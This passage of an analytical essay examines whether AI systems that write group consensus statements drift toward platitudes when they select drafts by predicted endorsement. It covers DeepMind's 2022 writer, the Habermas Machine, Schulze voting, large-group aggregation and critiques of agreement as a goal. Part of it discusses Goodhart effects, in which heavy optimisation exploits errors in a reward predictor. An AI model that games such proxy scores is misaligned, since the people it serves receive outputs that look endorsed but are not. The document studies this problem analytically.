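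Best-of-n selection would need an impractical number of drafts to produce this reversal. At λ = 4 the writer has moved about 7 nats from the base model, which would take roughly 3,600 drafts. At λ = 8 it has moved about 30 nats, which would take about 40 trillion. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains that to imitate a very sharp reweighting, a system must draw enough drafts to have a good chance of including the best one, and the best ones are extremely rare. A trained writer is not limited by drawing and discarding drafts, though it may collapse or run into the predictor's errors long before moving 30 nats.

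With different numbers, the reversal can occur at a practical number of drafts. Suppose general drafts have an average lead of only half a point and a variance of 0.25, so their scores are half as spread out as those of specific drafts. This could happen if nearly everyone mildly approves of a platitude and nobody is enthusiastic. The table shows the general share under ordinary best-of-n selection for both sets of numbers, calculated by numerical integration.

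| Drafts (n) | Lead of 1, general variance 0.75 | Lead of 0.5, general variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 26% |
| 16 | 52% | 14% |
| 64 | 60% | 4% |

General drafts have the higher average score in both columns. With the larger lead and wider spread, choosing from sixty-four drafts triples the general share. With the smaller lead and narrower spread, general statements do slightly better at four drafts but almost disappear at sixty-four. In this second case, the typical specific draft is still worse than the typical general one, but the best of sixty-four is usually a specific proposal that happens to suit everybody.

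Heavy search therefore produces a lasting drift towards generality only if most of the highest-scoring drafts are general. A higher average score for general drafts does not guarantee this. The pass/fail model is a special case in which all passing drafts tie for the top score and most of them are general.

### Errors at the top of the distribution

A draft can also rank highest because the predictor overrated it. Each predicted score is the draft's actual endorsement plus an error. Whether a search over many drafts finds ones with real support or ones with large positive errors depends on how often extreme values of each occur.

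Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the effect of optimisation depends on whether the errors have a heavy or a light tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and a light tail otherwise. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then stronger optimisation can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some writers achieve enormous predicted scores with no more true quality than the base model. The same contrast appears when the system keeps only drafts that score above a rising threshold, so it does not depend on the KL penalty.

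Rare prediction errors could therefore determine whether consensus statements drift toward the general or the specific. Suppose the predictor is accurate on average but occasionally overrates specific drafts by a wide margin, perhaps because they contain an official-looking figure. Heavy search would then favour specific drafts, whatever the residents think of them. It would favour platitudes if the large errors occurred on those instead. Checking the predictor's average error for each kind of draft would not reveal either problem.

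Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are predictors trained to score the answers of chat assistants. One model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a language model looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. This mildly supports the calculation with normal scores. But the researchers could observe only the total scores, not the errors within them, and neither model was built to predict agreement within a group.

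Scores on a seven-point agreement scale cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, because they cannot exceed seven. But the ceiling causes a different problem if many drafts score close to it. There is then little basis for choosing among them, and the result depends on which kind of draft reaches the ceiling more often, much as in the pass/fail model.

The effect of optimising a prediction depends on how its errors relate to true quality, as well as on the size of the errors' tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They trace the difference to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between goal and error also matters.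 In one of its examples, the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and optimisation drives the goal towards zero. A predictor that overrates general drafts is a milder case of dependence, since its error varies with the kind of draft. Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result for light tails requires errors to be unrelated to true quality, so it does not cover this predictor.

Researchers could find out which kind of draft dominates the top scores without running a separate selection for every n. They would have the base model write a large pool of drafts on one question, record each draft's predicted group score, and ask human coders who had not seen the scores to rate how specific the drafts were. Averaging the specificity ratings with weights of n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the draft's rank by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), would estimate the average specificity of the drafts that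 best-of-n selects, for any n. The pool would have to be large, because at n = 64, 96% of the weight falls on the top 5% of drafts, which is only 100 drafts in a pool of 2,000.

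## DeepMind's 2022 consensus writer: the best of sixteen drafts

The worked calculation compared a single draft with the best of four, sixteen and sixty-four. Bakker and colleagues tested the comparison with sixteen on real people. Groups rated both single drafts and statements the system had chosen from sixteen drafts by the same writer, so any difference in the ratings should come from selection. Participants rated each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it, but not how specific it was. The experiment therefore directly measured how selection affects endorsement, but it gives only indirect evidence about generality.

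### Training the writer

The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them into 746 groups of four or five. Each group worked through several political questions, one per round. Members had five minutes to write an opinion of up to 200 words. For each draft, the consensus writer then received three to five of these opinions, which were either all of the group's or all but one or two.

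Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, generated 3,500 questions from 152 handwritten examples. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 2,922. They removed any that might provoke extremist views, and any that were too broad or too specific for reasonable people to disagree about. This filtering probably made compromise easier to find. Groups split into opposed camps were probably rarer in this experiment than in politics. In about half of the rounds, all members started on the same side of the question.

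Chinchilla also wrote the drafts. At first it worked from a prompt modelled on the reports of citizens' juries, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a public question. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of drafts that participants had rated highly for quality. The appendix gives the cutoff as an average above 5 on a seven-point scale, though the main text gives it as 6.

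When fine-tuning the writer, the researchers deliberately ignored the agreement ratings so that it would keep producing a variety of stances for selection to choose from. But fine-tuning took two rounds, and the drafts that participants rated in the second had already been chosen from sixteen for the highest predicted group score. Those drafts supplied 2,355 of the final 3,880 training examples, so the training data still reflected some selection for agreement. The researchers also suspect that people use quality as a proxy for agreement. The writer may therefore have already learned some of what selection favors. If so, comparing results with and without selection understates the effect of the whole procedure.

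### Training the predictor

Each participant in the training sessions rated six drafts for agreement, then rated them again in a new order. The researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of the participants because their two sets matched poorly. They built the predictor's 10,434 training pairs from the remaining ratings, with 6,639 from the first round of data collection and 3,795 from the second.

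Bakker and colleagues trained the predictor only on pairs of drafts that the same person had rated more than one point apart. They found that this made training faster and the predictor more accurate, even on closer pairs. But the predictor never trained on a choice between a draft that someone rated 5 and one they rated 6. Many choices between a general statement and a decent specific one could be this close, since people often agree with a principle only mildly. For such choices, the predictor has to extrapolate from stronger preferences.

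The predictor outperformed six simple alternatives, including always choosing the longer draft and choosing the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion, so it had learned something beyond length and repetition. The second round of data improved its accuracy by only about 1%, and the researchers stopped there, partly because of the cost. They did not report its accuracy separately for general and specific drafts, so readers cannot predict the direction of any drift.

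### The same writer with and without selection

The main evaluation tested four versions of the writer with 797 new participants. Two were the original Chinchilla, one prompted with examples and one without. The third was the fine-tuned writer producing a single draft. The fourth was the same fine-tuned writer producing sixteen drafts, from which the utilitarian rule selected the best. Each version contributed two statements per round.

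Before writing their opinions, participants rated a plain statement of the position, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." The table covers the divisive rounds, in which at least one member took the opposite side from the rest.

| Writer | Rounds with a unanimously accepted statement | Statements less divisive than the original position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted without examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |
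| Prompted with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned, single draft | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned, best of sixteen | 40.8% | 65.6% |

Selection raised unanimous acceptance by 8.9 percentage points and the share of less divisive statements by 6.8 points. The confidence intervals overlap slightly in both cases (for unanimity, 35.4–46.2% with selection and 26.8–36.9% without), but this does not rule out a real difference, especially as the same groups rated both kinds of statement.

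Selection raised individual ratings only slightly. Bakker and colleagues estimated the effect with an ordinal regression, which uses the order of the seven ratings without assuming equal steps between them. On topics used in training, the coefficient for selection was 0.12 (p = 0.011), so selection multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.13. Someone with a 60% chance of accepting an unselected draft would have about a 63% chance of accepting a selected one. On topics new to the models, the coefficient was 0.26, which would raise the same 60% chance to 66%.

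This gain is proportionally larger when everyone must accept, as in the worked calculation. If five people decide independently, raising each person's chance of acceptance from 60% to 63% makes unanimous acceptance about a quarter more likely. The observed rise from 31.9% to 40.8% is proportionally about the same.

Fine-tuning raised individual ratings more than selection did (a coefficient of 0.40 on familiar topics) but, unlike selection, barely changed unanimity on divisive questions. Perhaps better writing pleased people who already agreed without winning over those who didn't.

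The 40.8% figure counts a round if either of its two statements won unanimous acceptance, so the rate for a single statement is lower. If the two statements succeeded or failed independently, the single-statement rates would be about 23% with selection and 17% without. Acceptance also requires only that each person "somewhat agrees", so a general statement can pass without anyone liking it much. The other measure, divisiveness, ignores neutral ratings. A draft with two supporters and three indifferent readers counts as completely undivided, which could make bland statements look better than they are.

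Even so, the gain is much smaller than a perfect predictor would have produced with sixteen independent drafts. If each draft had a 17% chance of unanimous acceptance, a perfect predictor would find a draft that everyone accepted about 95% of the time. The actual rate was probably nearer 23%. Some questions may have had no such draft, and on others the predictor may have missed one that existed.

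This also limits how much drift towards generality to expect from this system. The large drift at sixteen drafts in the worked calculation depended on a predictor that made no mistakes. If selection raises acceptance only slightly, it cannot be sorting drafts very effectively by what people actually accept, so any drift that depends on such sorting should also be slight. The exception is a predictor that systematically overrates general drafts, which could make the statements much more general while barely changing how many people accept them.

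### Why did people prefer the selected statements?

The selected statements may have been more general, but they could also have been better compromises or better written. Bakker and colleagues write that they "do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". The selected statements also received more "excellent" ratings for quality, which suggests that better writing was at least part of the reason.

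Some of the evidence counts against blandness as the main explanation. If the system had succeeded by avoiding anything objectionable, one would expect less disagreement and more mild agreement. Instead, the researchers report that the benefits were clearest at the upper end of the agreement scale. They suggest this may be because their participants were fairly alike and already agreed a good deal. The comparison also covers all the baselines, so fine-tuning may account for part of this pattern.

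In a separate evaluation, participants rated the system's statements alongside opinions written by other members of their group, and rated the best statement above the best opinion 65% of the time. The opinions were not attempts at consensus, so if the statements won by avoiding the disagreement, their advantage should have been largest where people disagreed most. But the statements won only slightly more often on divisive questions than on the others (66% against 63%, a difference well within the margin of error). This is weak evidence against avoidance, because a good compromise should also do better when people disagree.

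### The test for statements that suit any group

Bakker and colleagues were concerned that their system might have learned to write statements that almost anyone would like, whatever the group's opinions. They could check this because some statements in the evaluation drew on only three or four of the five members' opinions, and participants were not told whose had been left out. If the system was writing the same agreeable text for every group, leaving out someone's opinion should not have changed that person's rating.

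People whose opinions had been included agreed with the statements more than those whose opinions had been left out, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups thought the statements were about equally well written; their quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, and the interval included zero. The effect on agreement was larger than the effect on quality ratings, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0036).

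This rules out the simplest form of the drift toward generality, in which every group receives the same platitude. It also shows that the selected statements were not general enough for everyone to accept them equally.

However, a statement can be tailored to a group and still be more general than it needs to be. Suppose three residents want speed limits of 20, 25 and 30 mph, and the system leaves out a fourth who wants 40. "The limit should be 30 or lower" fits the three included opinions but not the fourth, so it would produce a gap in agreement between the included and excluded residents. Yet it is more general than "The limit should be 25", which might have been an acceptable compromise. The exclusion test can't detect a drift toward generality within the group because it compares people who rated the same statement. Detecting it would require comparing different statements for the same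 people.

The half-point gap is also hard to interpret. It might be small because the statements were general enough for most outsiders to accept. But many groups were nearly unanimous from the start, so even a specific statement could have suited an excluded member whose opinion was much the same as that of the others in the group.

The researchers reported the test only for the version with selection. Running it on the single drafts too would show whether selection changes the gap between included and excluded members. If selection favours wording that people in general accept, excluded members should gain along with everyone else. If it favours wording that fits the included opinions more closely, the gap should widen. Bakker and colleagues also evaluated single drafts, so the ratings for this comparison may already exist.

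### Two examples

The three opinions on speed limits described at the beginning come from a printed example that the researchers chose at random from the divisive questions with three opinions. The selected statement says that current speed limits are appropriate and calls for stricter enforcement, particularly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools. It also calls for teaching people how driving too fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution. It uses the "We believe" form that the system's 2024 successor also used for statements of shared values, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes.

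This statement answers the question and is incompatible with the second participant's wish to lower the limits, so it is more than a platitude like "Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them." But it is less specific than some of the opinions behind it. It leaves out the first participant's proposal to cut the 30 mph limit, the only figure anyone mentioned. On the specificity scale Ravi and colleagues used, it would probably get 1 for a general direction, or perhaps 2 for naming where enforcement should be stricter.

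The second participant gave fuel use and pollution as reasons for lower limits. The statement keeps these concerns but drops the lower limits, and makes fuel and pollution the subject of an education campaign that none of the three participants had proposed. This reverses the pattern in Sunstein's endangered-species case, which suggested that selection might keep a measure and drop the reasons for it. The other two participants can easily accept more education because they give up almost nothing by doing so.

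We can't tell whether selection removed the 30 mph proposal, because the writer may have left it out of all sixteen drafts. To find out, we would need to see the rejected drafts and their predicted scores.

The appendix to Bakker and colleagues' paper also includes an example about smoking, in which the selected statement takes a clear side and one participant dissents. The utilitarian rule allows this because strong support from most members can outweigh one person's opposition. A rule that required everyone's acceptance would have been more likely to select a vaguer statement. Two examples are too few to show how often selection favours specific statements over general ones, but they show that the best of sixteen drafts is not always a platitude.

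### Why changing the welfare function made no difference

The smoking example suggests that a rule giving more weight to dissenters might choose different statements. The researchers tested this by running the system with utilitarian, egalitarian and product welfare functions, then calculating each group's welfare from its members' actual ratings. If the functions worked as intended, the statements each one chose should have scored highest on the measure it maximizes, which is the average rating for the utilitarian function and the minimum rating for the egalitarian one.

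None of the three showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, utilitarian statements did better than egalitarian ones on the egalitarian measure.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian rule was already helping the least satisfied members, so the three functions favored much the same statements. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that five people's scores for each draft are independent and normally distributed. The correlation between a draft's average score and its lowest score is still 0.67, because the lowest score is part of the average. If half of the variation in scores is common to all five people, perhaps because some drafts are better written, the correlation rises to 0.91, and the draft that scores best on one measure will often score best on the other.

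Other aggregation rules often select the same response too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied four voting rules to simulated juries, most of which represented the views of a single century. On questions about gender equality and marriage, all four rules selected the same response for five of the eight juries. Two of the three exceptions were the juries with mixed membership. The choice of rule may matter most in groups more divided than those DeepMind recruited.

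Another reason could be that sixteen drafts are too few to include one that greatly raises the lowest score while lowering the average. The drafts may also have been similar, because the writer sampled each word from only the most probable options, up to a combined probability of 80%, which excludes unusual continuations. The researchers shuffled the order of the opinions for each draft to try to make the drafts more varied. But if all sixteen still contained much the same compromise, no aggregation rule could select a different one.

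Prediction errors would hurt the egalitarian rule more than the utilitarian one. Averaging five people's predicted scores cancels out some of the errors, whereas the minimum is a single predicted score and tends to be one that is too low. If all five people like a draft equally and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest predicted score varies about 1.5 times as much as the average. This could explain why the utilitarian statements did better even for the least satisfied member.

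The predictor's training creates a further problem for the egalitarian rule. An example from a lecture by Bakker gives the predicted scores of three people for two statements:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | −10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | −10 |
| Statement B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule chooses A and the egalitarian rule chooses B. Suppose the predictor gives the first person 15 more points for both statements. The totals become 24 for A and 23 for B, so the utilitarian rule still chooses A. But the lowest scores become 5 for A and 3 for B, so the egalitarian rule now chooses A too.

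The training would not favour either set of scores. The predictor learned only from pairs of drafts rated by the same person, and its training penalty depends on the difference between the two scores. The first person prefers B by 10 points in both cases. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores therefore does not affect training or the utilitarian choice, but it can change who counts as the least satisfied member. The scores may be roughly comparable between people in practice, because a single model produces them all. The researchers assumed that they were, but the pairwise training does not ensure it.

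The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether an egalitarian rule would push statements further towards generality. The intended rule may have had no effect, or the system may not have applied it accurately enough to show one. Researchers could check by scoring the same sets of sixteen drafts under all three functions and counting how often the winners differ. If they rarely differ, the drafts or the rules are too similar for the choice of function to matter. If they often differ but people rate the winners alike, the predictor is the more likely cause of the null result.

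## The Habermas Machine: simulated elections and the warning about large groups

DeepMind's second consensus writer also chooses among sixteen drafts, but it does so by predicting how each member of a group would rank them and counting these rankings as votes. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Outside judges also rated how clear and informative some of the statements were, which comes closer to measuring generality than anything in the 2022 study.

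### From opinions to a revised statement

People take part in groups of about five but never talk to each other directly. Each person writes an opinion, on average 65 words long. As in the 2022 system, a fine-tuned language model writes the drafts and an endorsement predictor scores each one for each person. The new system ranks the drafts for each person by these scores, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule.

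The system runs this simulated election several times, usually producing four winners. The group members rank the winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. Each person then writes a critique of that statement, and the system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, which the group also ranks. Finally, everyone chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. A round takes about fifteen minutes.

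Tessler and colleagues report that the system samples 16 drafts for each simulated election, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number. A later essay by the system's developers mentions 32, but only as an example of how many drafts such a system might generate. Each of the four winners comes from its own election, so the group's first choice draws on 64 drafts.

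The group's own vote gives some protection against the predictor's errors. A platitude that the predictor overrates may win a simulated election, but it then has to beat three other statements in a vote by real readers. The vote doesn't help if all four winners are platitudes, or if people actually prefer platitudes.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time. If one draft beats every other draft by a majority, it wins. The method is more complicated when the majorities go round in a circle, as they do for these seven residents:

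| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 mph outside the school | 20 mph in all built-up areas | Roads should be safe |
| 2 | 20 mph in all built-up areas | Roads should be safe | 20 mph outside the school |
| 2 | Roads should be safe | 20 mph outside the school | 20 mph in all built-up areas |

The school draft beats the built-up-areas draft by 5 votes to 2. The built-up-areas draft beats the safe-roads draft, also by 5 to 2. But the safe-roads draft beats the school draft by 4 to 3, so each draft loses to one of the others.

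To break the circle, the method also counts indirect wins, each of which is only as strong as its weakest step. The school draft beats the safe-roads draft indirectly, through the built-up-areas draft. Both steps have 5 votes, so this win has a strength of 5. The safe-roads draft's direct win over the school draft has a strength of only 4, so the school draft ranks higher. The school draft also beats the built-up-areas draft directly with 5 votes, while the best indirect win in the other direction has a strength of 4, so it ranks above that draft too and wins the election.

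Rankings avoid the 2022 system's problem of comparing scores between people, because a person's ranking stays the same when all their scores rise by the same amount.

However, rankings also discard how strongly people feel, which can help or hurt general drafts. Suppose three residents give the school draft 6 and the other two give it 2, while all five give the more general safe-roads draft 5. The safe-roads draft has the higher average (5 against 4.4) but loses the vote 3 to 2. Now suppose three residents give the built-up-areas draft 4 and the other two give it 7, while all five still give the safe-roads draft 5. The built-up-areas draft, which is more specific, has the higher average (5.2 against 5), but the safe-roads draft wins the vote 3 to 2.

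Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with a property called independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a draft do not split its vote. This affects generality because a writer may produce the same platitude many times. If each person ranks the copies together, ten copies have the same chance of winning as one. In the pass/fail calculation, by contrast, the more numerous kind of passing draft won more often. Chooi and colleagues warn that the protection applies only to exact clones. If people rank two similar drafts even slightly differently, the number of versions can still affect the result.

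### Were the statements informative?

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the mediators' 44%, and they agreed more strongly with the machine's.

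Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the groups, judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative (a coefficient of 0.449, p = 0.001). If this coefficient comes from an ordinal regression like the one in the 2022 study, the machine's statements had about 1.6 times the odds of a higher rating. The judges also found them less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

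These ratings are evidence against the idea that the machine's statements won support by being nearly empty. Readers would be unlikely to rate "Roads should be safe for everyone who uses them" as more informative than a mediator's sincere attempt to summarise five opinions.

But the ratings don't show how selection affected content. The human mediators and the machine differed in more than the number of drafts they considered, so a language model might have written more informative statements than the mediators even without selection. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer (126 words against 105), and the judges may have found them more informative for that reason. The researchers did adjust the participants' endorsement ratings for length and still found an advantage for the machine.

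An informative statement can also be general. For example, "Some of us worry about road deaths and others about journey times, and any change should take both into account" tells an outsider a good deal about the group but is compatible with almost any speed limit.

Changes in people's opinions are further evidence that the statements had content. Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a definite position on each question, such as "Taxes are too high." In the first of three main samples, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become more united. Empty statements would be unlikely to move people towards a shared answer to a specific question, so some of the high endorsement may reflect people changing their minds rather than statements that avoided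 the disagreement.

### What the simulated election contributed

The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed, a procedure known as ablation. An online explainer, *Habermas Machine*, describes the four versions they compared:

| | With a simulated election | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned writer | Full system | Single draft |
| Original writer | Best of sixteen, no fine-tuning | Single draft, no fine-tuning |

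The developers wrote in a later essay that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. In the 2022 experiment, though, fine-tuning had raised individual ratings more than selection did. The predictor may have improved since then.

This result makes a drift towards generality more plausible but does not show that one occurred. It suggests that the predictor could identify the drafts people would endorse, which was in doubt after the 2022 results. But, as in 2022, the endorsement ratings cannot show why people preferred the selected drafts.

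Researchers would not need to recruit new groups to test whether the simulated election makes statements more general, because DeepMind has published the data from its evaluations. Human coders who did not know which version had produced each statement could score its specificity on the scale from Ravi and colleagues. If the election has this effect, statements from the two versions with an election should score lower than those from the two without. This would be the most direct evidence so far, although it would compare only one draft with sixteen, and the main article reports no results for other numbers of drafts.

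The explainer describes a session from the ablation experiment in which five people discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The full system's statement won the first vote. It acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, an idea none of the participants had suggested.

Like the education campaign in the 2022 statement about speed limits, this was an added proposal that few people would oppose. Unlike a platitude, such a proposal recommends an action, but it avoids the question the group disagreed about. The voting statement also took a side, and one participant still disagreed at the end.

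### Can critiques restore content?

A score of 3 out of 7 shows that a resident finds something wrong with a statement, but a critique such as "You have left out the 30 mph limit" also shows what to add. Unlike selection, a critique can therefore change what the drafts contain.

In the three main samples, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64–68% of the time. To test whether they did so simply because it came later and they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't, even after adjustment for length.

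The researchers also measured how closely the statements reflected majority and minority opinions. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They placed the texts on a line running from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" on the question, and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the opinions on each side. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority's opinions all sat at 1 on the line and the minority's at 0, the average statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

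Tessler and colleagues interpret this as the system incorporating dissenting views, but the measure cannot show how it did so. Suppose most of a group wants a 20 mph limit and the initial statement proposes one. A revision might make the statement more specific by keeping the proposal but exempting main roads, as the minority asked. Another might make it more general by saying only that the council should review the limit. Both would move towards the middle of the line. The finding that 96% of the statements fell within the range of the group's opinions is ambiguous in the same way, because a vague statement would also fall there.

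A critique probably prompts the writer to add detail if it says something is missing, and to remove detail if it objects to what is there. The system then selects among the revised drafts by predicted agreement, so a draft with restored detail has to win another simulated election. In the session on compulsory voting, the revised statements changed only minor points.

The judges' ratings cannot show whether critiques add content, because the comparison with human mediators had no critique stage. Asking outside judges to rate initial and revised statements for specificity would show this.

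### Why larger groups may be different

In a later essay, the developers warn that simply expanding the procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." The informative statements came from small groups, they note, and may not be typical of larger, more diverse populations. Tessler and colleagues did not test this, since their groups had no more than five people. Their virtual citizens' assembly had 200 participants but used the same small-group procedure, so it shows that the system works with a representative sample of the population but not whether it can write one statement for 200 people.

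In a small group, the writer can choose details to suit the people in it. Suppose 80% of residents would accept any given detail of a road policy, independently of one another. The chance that all five members of a group accept a given detail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a writer with ten details to choose from would typically find three that suit everybody. The chance falls to 11% for a group of ten and about one in 70,000 for a group of fifty, so a writer who needs everyone's agreement would have to leave out nearly all the details.

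The Schulze method does not require everyone's agreement, so this calculation overstates the problem for the Habermas Machine. But adding details can also reduce support for a statement to less than a majority. If 80% of a large population independently accepts each detail, and people reject any statement containing a detail they dislike, 51% would accept a statement with three details and 41% would accept one with four.

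Voting in a large group also follows the population's preferences more closely. Suppose that 60% of a town's residents prefer the safe-roads draft to the 20 mph draft. In a random group of five, the safe-roads draft wins 68% of the time, so the more specific draft often wins by chance. In a group of 1,001, the safe-roads draft wins almost every time. If only 45% of residents prefer the safe-roads draft, it wins 41% of the time in groups of five and less than one time in 1,000 in groups of 1,001. Under majority voting, a larger group therefore makes the result more predictable, but not necessarily more general. Whether the result becomes more general depends on which kind of draft most people prefer, which the small-group experiments did not measure.

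Large groups also create a problem of length. Five opinions of 65 words total 325 words, which the system condenses into a statement of about 126. A thousand opinions total 65,000 words. Even if many of them repeat the same points, a statement of the same length can include only a tiny fraction of the detail. Tessler and colleagues suggest that newer language models could read a thousand opinions at once, but the statement would still have to leave out most of that detail.

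Large groups also make mistakes harder to catch. In a group of five, a member who can see the others' opinions can notice that a statement omits a neighbour's main concern, but nobody is likely to check a statement against a thousand opinions. The developers point out that it would be difficult even to tell whether a statement relied on opinions that nobody had expressed.

### Merging small groups step by step

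The developers propose a possible solution they call hierarchical aggregation. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system writes a statement for each table, then combines the statements from ten tables at a time to produce ten broader ones. It then merges these ten into a single statement for everyone.

This would make the task easier for the writer, which would never have to read more than ten texts at once. Residents could also inspect the statements at every level and see where a proposal disappeared. The developers stress these advantages and call for tests in real settings. Even the first level would go beyond the existing evidence, because the tables are twice as large as the groups in the experiments.

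Merging does not reduce the total amount of condensing, though. If every statement has 126 words, the first level condenses 650 words of opinions by a factor of about five. The next two levels each condense ten statements into one. Together, the three levels condense the original 65,000 words by a factor of about 500, the same as a single step would.

A bias towards generality could also build up from level to level. Suppose that 20% of first-level drafts are general and that selection doubles the odds of a general statement. After one round of selection, 33% of statements are general. If the writer then produces general drafts as often as it receives general statements, the same selection raises the share to 50% at the second level and 67% at the third. This assumes that general inputs lead to general drafts, which is probably true because a writer that receives ten statements without a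 speed limit in them is less likely to propose one. If selection favoured specific drafts instead, merging would strengthen that tendency too.

The developers' example also leaves open whose agreement the system would predict at the upper levels. The endorsement predictor learned to predict one person's agreement with a draft from that person's opinion. The system could treat each table's statement as a person's opinion, but anyone who disagreed with their own table would then have no further influence. It could instead predict the agreement of every resident at every level, but the final statement would then have to appeal to all 1,000 people, which is the large-group problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

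Merging might preserve more content if the system treated the table statements as part of the result. A report could give the merged statement first, followed by the specific proposals that many tables supported and the points where the tables differed. The system could also send the merged statement back to the tables for critiques. To test these changes, researchers would need to score how specific the statements are at each level and compare the final one with a statement written in a single step.

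Another option is to select statements partly for their content. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a group score that combines predicted endorsement with rewards for covering the main clusters of opinion and representing minorities, and a penalty for omitting important critiques. Each draft would also have to include a line naming an unresolved conflict. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for testing, so there are no results yet.

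The penalty for omissions could help keep specific proposals in the statement. The coverage score is less reliable for this because it measures how similar the statement's clauses are to people's contributions. A clause such as "The limit should balance the needs of drivers and pedestrians" may closely resemble what both sides wrote without resolving their disagreement. A designer who wanted to prevent drift toward generality would still need a separate measure of what the statement rules out.

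### Is agreement the right aim?

Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself, however specific the statements are. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. On his account, Habermas thinks people in a discussion must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it. They may discover that their positions are irreconcilable, and any conclusion should remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine's process cannot end without an agreement. Volpe also questions the nature of AI-generated agreement.

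The voting rule supports part of this objection. The Schulze method always returns a winner, or several if there is a tie, even if everyone dislikes all the drafts. A ranking shows which draft a person prefers but not whether they find it acceptable. The researchers did ask participants how strongly they agreed with the statements, so a group's ratings could reveal a failure that the election result didn't show. A simple improvement would be to add "We have no joint statement" to the options that people rank.

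In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that disagreement and emotional reactions are useful because they help people understand each other's values. He doubts that isolated people responding to a machine are deliberating at all, and asks whether the system "simply" helps them find a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions. Participants' opinions did shift, which suggests that the statements did more than offer agreeable wording. But his complaint that the study did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants still stands.

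Tessler and colleagues anticipated the question of whether agreement is desirable, and reply that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions rather than a single view. People might endorse it as the outcome of a fair process, or as shared information for later decisions, without agreeing with all of it. In a later essay, the developers add that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y."

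This reply does not fully match the experiments, which asked participants whether they personally agreed with each statement. Some may have considered the fairness of the process when they answered, but the ratings do not show how many.

Describing disagreements could make statements more useful. For example, "We all want a 20 mph limit outside the school, but we disagree about the main roads" includes a specific proposal and shows what remains to be decided. However, selection for agreement could favour "Some of us want lower limits and others do not." Everyone can accept this because it is true, but it does not rule out any speed limit.

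## Experiments with a known true score: how much search the data can support

DeepMind's experiments compared single drafts with the best of sixteen, so they could not show at what point a higher predicted score stops meaning more actual endorsement. To find that point, people would have to rate statements chosen from 4, 64, 1,000 and more drafts, often enough to reveal small differences. Researchers who study chat assistants avoid this by replacing the people with a large reward model. They treat its scores as the true scores and use them to label the better answer in each of many pairs. They then train a smaller model to predict these labels, optimise for the smaller model's scores, and check how the large model scores the winning answers. They can do this at any amount of search.

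The small model corresponds to the endorsement predictor, and the large one to the people whose endorsements it predicts. However, the answers respond to requests for code, facts or stories, not to a group's opinions. The experiments are therefore evidence about search and prediction errors, and only indirectly about consensus statements.

### How the true score rises and falls

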